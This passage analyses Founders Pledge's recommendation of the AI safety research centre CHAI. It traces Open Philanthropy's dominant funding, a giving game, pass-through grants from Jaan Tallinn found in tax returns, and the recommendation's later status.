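The write-up also gives no figure for room for more funding, meaning how much money CHAI could use well beyond what it already expected to receive. This omission is harder to excuse. In the 2017 post, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity specialist estimated that the Center for Health Security could use another $500,000 a year and the Stanford initiative at least $1 million to $2 million, but Dewey gave no figure for CHAI. The post says only that the listed organisations could use "fairly arbitrary amounts" from individuals.

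The best public figures were on the 2016 grant page. Russell told Open Philanthropy that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. The launch grant therefore probably had a large counterfactual effect, since CHAI might not have opened in 2016 without it. A later gift can't be credited with the same effect because the centre was already open.

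When a charity has one dominant funder, an extra donation may have no effect on it. Suppose CHAI plans to spend $2 million next year, and Open Philanthropy intends to cover whatever other donors do not. If a Founders Pledge member gives $100,000, Open Philanthropy then gives $1.9 million. CHAI's budget stays the same, and Open Philanthropy has $100,000 more to spend elsewhere. But if Open Philanthropy has already fixed its grant, CHAI has $100,000 more, at least until the next renewal, when Open Philanthropy may take the extra money into account.

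Open Philanthropy's direct grants to CHAI show how much the situation changed:

- In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year.
- In November 2019 it added $200,000 over two years (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*).
- In January 2021 it recommended a five-year renewal (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*), which now stands at $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year.

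According to the independent reviewer's surveys, CHAI spent $2 million in 2019, so the launch grant covered a little over half of that year's costs. A donor who followed the recommendation in 2019 could reasonably think there was a gap to fill, although CHAI ended the year with about $4.65 million in cash and pledges. By late 2020, CHAI planned to spend $2.2 million in 2021, which the renewal alone would cover. At the end of 2021 it had about $11 million, or roughly six years of spending. Founders Pledge probably revised its write-up just before the gap closed.

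Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the renewal in April 2024, so the original figure may have been different. In June 2022 the EA Forum entry listed Open Philanthropy's total support as over $17.1 million, about $600,000 less than the three grants now add up to. If the update accounts for the difference, the original renewal was worth almost $2.3 million a year, which doesn't change the conclusion.

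In December 2021, Townsend was unsure how much CHAI was limited by funding rather than by a shortage of skilled and experienced people. If the main limit was people, more money would have achieved little, regardless of how much each funder gave.

### The case for giving anyway

One argument for small donors is that their money can be more flexible. University rules can delay hiring a contractor or buying equipment, and BERI exists partly to avoid these delays. In 2017 Dewey suggested that donors support CHAI through BERI unless they were planning a large gift. BERI had already helped CHAI with its website and events, and Open Philanthropy expected that BERI might later supply engineers or illustrators.

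Giving through BERI avoided the university's restrictions, but Open Philanthropy, CHAI's dominant funder, was also funding CHAI this way. It had recommended $403,890 to BERI for CHAI in July 2017, before the two 2019 grants, and later added $1,126,160, mainly for a computing cluster.

The better argument is that CHAI would have few other supporters to turn to if Open Philanthropy changed its priorities. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CHAI almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000, so about 95 per cent of the money from these three sources came from Open Philanthropy. (The Survival and Flourishing Fund's share was slightly higher if one uses the $799,000 that CHAI (2020) announced, and the entry leaves out government and university money.) Open Philanthropy itself saw value in having other funders. In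 2017 it paid for about 75 per cent of the Center for Health Security's budget and chose not to fund the rest because it thought the think tank would be stronger with more funders. Its later *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) makes a similar case for the whole field, arguing that new donors can help to build a more effective coalition.

Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's recorded support would have fallen to 75 per cent if the other donors had given about $5.7 million by June 2022 instead of $0.9 million. Ordinary small gifts could not have made up the difference, but gifts from a few founders who had just sold their companies might have.

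## The donations that followed and the later status of the recommendation

There is no public record of a founder giving CHAI money on that scale. The two donations linked to Founders Pledge whose amounts are known were both made in 2021 and total $45,610. Much more money reached CHAI's work through Founders Pledge's accounts, but another donor seems to have chosen where it went.

This difference matters because a payment from Founders Pledge can have several explanations. A member who had never heard of CHAI might give because Founders Pledge recommended it. A member who already admired Russell might use Founders Pledge only to handle the paperwork. In a pass-through grant, an outside donor or adviser has picked the recipient, and the money only passes through Founders Pledge's accounts. All three look the same in a list of payments, but the recommendation made a difference only in the first.

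### The giving game

The clearest case is a giving game, an event at which one person puts up the money and the participants decide which charities get it. Erik Bergman, a Founders Pledge member who co-founded the marketing company Catena Media, gave $100,000 for a game at the Founders Forum in London. An audience of founders, investors and other leaders heard about four opportunities that Founders Pledge recommended, and each person voted for one. Founders Pledge published the result on 23 July 2021:

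- CHAI: $43,280
- Philip Tetlock's forecasting research: $22,390
- Center for Security and Emerging Technology: $17,910
- Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme: $16,420

The organisers apparently split the money in proportion to the votes, so that each vote directed about $1,500. Founders Pledge does not give the number of votes, but the sums correspond exactly to 29, 15, 12 and 11 votes out of 67 when each share is rounded to a hundredth of a per cent.

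CHAI received this money because of the recommendation, since all four options came from Founders Pledge's list. It is less clear how much good the recommendation did, because Bergman had already decided to spend $100,000 on protecting humanity's long-term future. If CHAI had not been an option, the other three would presumably have shared its $43,280, so the recommendation moved money between charities with similar aims. Bergman also hoped to interest potential donors in these causes. Some of the audience may have given more later, but there is no record of whether anyone did.

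The vote suggests that founders found the case for CHAI persuasive, since CHAI got almost twice as many votes as Tetlock's research, which came second. It is weak evidence that they were right, because they chose based on what they heard at one event.

### The other documented gift

CHAI's *Spring Donations* reports the other donation, which was $2,330 from Founders Pledge in spring 2021. That spring, CHAI also received $17,746 from other donors through its online donation page. CHAI does not say whose money Founders Pledge was passing on. It could have come from one member, several members, or small public donations, and nothing shows why the donors chose CHAI.

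The $45,610 total is about 0.4 per cent of Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to CHAI, which Good Ventures lists as $11,955,246. Spread evenly over five years, that grant comes to about the same amount each week.

The total is also tiny by Founders Pledge's own standards. Its *2022 FP Impact Report* counts $66 million in funding to its recommended charities and funds since 2015, and the documented gifts to CHAI are less than 0.1% of that. Either members gave CHAI very little, or most of their gifts are private.

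Private gifts are quite possible, since Founders Pledge keeps some information about grantees confidential and its entry for CHAI gives no amount. The $45,610 is therefore a minimum, and a single large private gift from a founder would put the true total far above it.

### Public donations through Every.org

Non-members could also give to CHAI through a page under Founders Pledge's name on Every.org, an American donation website. The page, *The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)*, is still online and describes the centre in nearly the same words as the write-up, but Every.org no longer accepts donations through it.

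Three donors left comments there. One gave to support "reorienting the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems", a phrase that also appears in the write-up. This donor may have read Founders Pledge's case for CHAI, but the wording could equally have come from CHAI.

The amount these donors gave is unknown. Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc*, which uses data from American tax returns, shows that Every.org paid Founders Pledge's American charity $3,191,784 for all causes between 2020 and 2024. If 1.5 per cent of that was for CHAI, that share would exceed the two documented gifts combined. Some of the Every.org money may already be included in the $2,330.

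### Searching the tax returns

Founders Pledge operates through separate charities in the United States, Britain and Germany. The American charity, Founders Pledge Inc, must report its grants to the tax authorities every year, so its returns are the best place to look for larger sums.

Two lists of Founders Pledge's grants show no large direct grant to CHAI in 2023 or 2024. Grantexec's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists the 20 largest recipients of 2023, each of which received at least $565,000, and UC Berkeley is not among them. Nor is it among the 50 grants that Kindora lists from the 2024 return, in order of size down to $88,000. A gift the size of CHAI's share of the giving game would have been too small for either list. No figure is known for direct grants between 2019 and 2022. A payment to the university would not necessarily be for CHAI, because Founders Pledge has also funded the Berkeley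 Risk and Security Lab, which studies military technology.

Founders Pledge Inc gave BERI $881,000 for BERI's collaborations with CHAI and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and for MATS London, part of a training programme for AI safety researchers.

This payment was made in 2023, not 2024 as Grantexec lists it. The return that includes it reports total assets of $7,657,489, the figure ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* gives for the year ending in December 2023. Grantexec also labels the three previous returns a year late.

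The records of the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggest that the $881,000 was not the main result of the recommendation, even though it is about 19 times the two documented gifts combined.

### Jaan Tallinn's grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, has a changing group of assessors evaluate them, and recommends grants to wealthy donors, chiefly the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The donor's money then has to pass through a charity's accounts. The fund has its own account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation but occasionally sends grants through donor-advised funds elsewhere. It does not name Founders Pledge as one of these channels, but the sums make it very likely that Founders Pledge was one.

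Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists five payments from Founders Pledge Inc to BERI. Four of them match gifts from Tallinn exactly:

| Year | Founders Pledge Inc to BERI | Apparent match among Tallinn's gifts | Part for the CHAI collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | One gift of $20,000 | None |
| 2021 | $1,596,000 | Six gifts totalling $1,596,000 | $248,000, and probably another $247,000 |
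| 2022 | $318,000 | Two gifts totalling $318,000 | $168,000 |
| 2023 | $881,000 | Three gifts with $1,100,000 left to pay | Unclear |
| 2024 | $371,000 | Three gifts with $371,000 left to pay | None named |

The 2022 figures are the easiest to match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists Tallinn as the source of $168,000 for BERI's work with CHAI and $150,000 for its work with another group, known as ALL. These add up to $318,000, the amount Founders Pledge Inc reported as a single payment for the same two collaborations.

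Founders Pledge Inc named six purposes for 2021, and six of Tallinn's gifts add up to the exact amount. The fund lists one of these gifts, for $247,000, as general support for BERI, but CHAI announced in December 2020 that BERI would use the money for its collaboration with CHAI.

In the later years, the fund paid part of some grants in advance and deducted these advances from the final amount. Tallinn's three grants to BERI in the fund's 2024 round totaled $411,000. The fund had advanced $40,000 of this, and Founders Pledge Inc paid the remaining $371,000.

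Only the $881,000 does not match exactly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $631,000 for the CHAI collaboration, including a $150,000 advance, and $522,000 for the cybersecurity centre. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that in the following round Tallinn still had $97,000 to pay to MATS London. After subtracting the advance, the three amounts total $1.1 million, $219,000 more than Founders Pledge Inc paid. Another account may have covered the difference. If no project received more from Founders Pledge than the fund still owed it, CHAI's part of the $881,000 was between $262,000 and $481,000.

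Despite this gap, Tallinn almost certainly chose the recipient. The purposes are the same, and other payments in the same return, including $909,000 to the Center for AI Safety and $565,000 for The Unjournal, match Tallinn's gifts to the nearest thousand dollars.

There is no evidence that Founders Pledge's research persuaded Tallinn to support CHAI, and Tallinn had closer connections to the centre than Founders Pledge had. Andrew Critch, who set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, also co-founded BERI and used to work full-time as a researcher at CHAI. The fund also has its own process for choosing grants, in which assessors estimate how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant and the donor decides how much to rely on each assessor.

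On these figures, roughly $0.9 million to $1.1 million for CHAI's collaboration with BERI passed through Founders Pledge between 2021 and 2023, at least 20 times as much as the two documented gifts. Moving the money was a useful service, but without evidence that the recommendation influenced Tallinn, Founders Pledge should not get credit for the decision to give it.

### Giving What We Can's listing

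Founders Pledge's recommendation also reached donors through another adviser, Giving What We Can. On its page *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)*, the charity explains that it used to recommend CHAI because of a Founders Pledge evaluation "highlighting its cost-effectiveness". It also says that CHAI had an impressive research output and had received money from Open Philanthropy.

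This description gives Founders Pledge too much credit, because its write-up contains no estimate of cost-effectiveness. Giving What We Can also partly counted the same judgement twice, since Founders Pledge had relied on Open Philanthropy.

Giving What We Can later removed CHAI from its recommendations. It does not evaluate individual charities, so it relies on other organisations to do this well. In 2023 it investigated some of these evaluators, and afterwards it recommended only charities supported by an evaluator it had examined. It wrote in an earlier version of the page that it had not yet investigated Founders Pledge but expected to do so soon.

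CHAI lost its place because Giving What We Can had not yet examined Founders Pledge, not because anyone had found fault with the centre. Donors can still give to CHAI through Giving What We Can's website. The current version of the page omits the remark about Founders Pledge and refers to evaluators that Giving What We Can has examined and "chosen to rely on". Whether Giving What We Can has since examined Founders Pledge's research on AI is unclear from the page, which still contains no finding against CHAI.

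### The 2024 AI recommendations

Founders Pledge still presented CHAI as a recommended charity in July 2021, when it announced the results of the giving game. In June 2024, it published a 140-page technical report on advanced AI by its researcher Tom Barnes, along with a shorter version for donors. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* summarises the argument that highly capable general AI will probably arrive within a couple of decades and could arrive within a few years. It adds that companies are racing to build this AI without enough caution, and that governments lack the staff and expertise to respond and may fall under the influence of the companies they should regulate.

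Founders Pledge set four priorities for donors and recommended one organisation for each:

- **Making the world more resilient:** the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.
- **Improving governments' capacity:** the Institute for Law and AI.
- **Coordinating the major players:** the Effective Institutions Project.
- **Advancing technical safety research:** FAR AI, a research non-profit.

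(Founders Pledge does not pair them explicitly. It says that the four organisations cover its "respective" focus areas, and this list follows the order in which it names them.)

CHAI is not among the four priorities, although it fit all three of the 2019 report's approaches to AI risk to some extent. By 2024 three of the four were about institutions, and the fourth, FAR AI, was technical. Barnes spent part of that year on secondment to the British government, and his main conclusion was that governments were not prepared for dangers that might come very soon. A donor who agrees with this has less reason to fund an academic centre whose students take years to train.

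Still, the omission was not a decision against CHAI. Founders Pledge described the four as organisations it had "recently evaluated", and said it was evaluating others and hoped to recommend more. It gave no sign that it had re-evaluated CHAI. It may have thought that CHAI no longer needed the money, since Open Philanthropy's five-year renewal still had well over a year to run, but it did not give this as a reason.

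### The status of the recommendation in 2026

Founders Pledge's old write-up was still online in June 2026 and still had a section headed "Why do we recommend them?" The database of past grantees also included CHAI in March 2026, but being listed there is not a recommendation.

Founders Pledge has made no known announcement withdrawing the recommendation, and no known recent statement that it still stands. It published a re-evaluation of Tetlock's research, which had been on the same list, but no similar document about CHAI has been found. Most likely, staff stopped promoting the recommendation some time after July 2021 and left the page up. That would be an ordinary oversight, but a donor who finds the page today could easily mistake an argument from about 2020 for current advice.

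Founders Pledge now also offers donors interested in AI its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which pools their money and lets staff choose the grants. The fund also covers other dangers. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), the organisation co-founded a consortium of funders that year to reduce nuclear risks. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and selected 12 projects.

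Money for AI work also still passes through Founders Pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $527,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2025 and $432,000 in 2026, with Founders Pledge as the receiving charity both times. The fund also offered up to $38,000 more in 2025 and up to $650,000 more in 2026 if the think tank raised money elsewhere. Nearly all of this money comes from Tallinn. He was already supporting the think tank through Founders Pledge in 2023, before the charity named it in the AI report.

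FAR AI's funding shows a similar pattern. Founders Pledge Inc paid it $367,304 in 2024, the year of the recommendation. That year, $363,000 of Tallinn's grant to FAR AI from the same year's round was still unpaid. If Founders Pledge handled that money, only about $4,300 of its payment came from anyone else.
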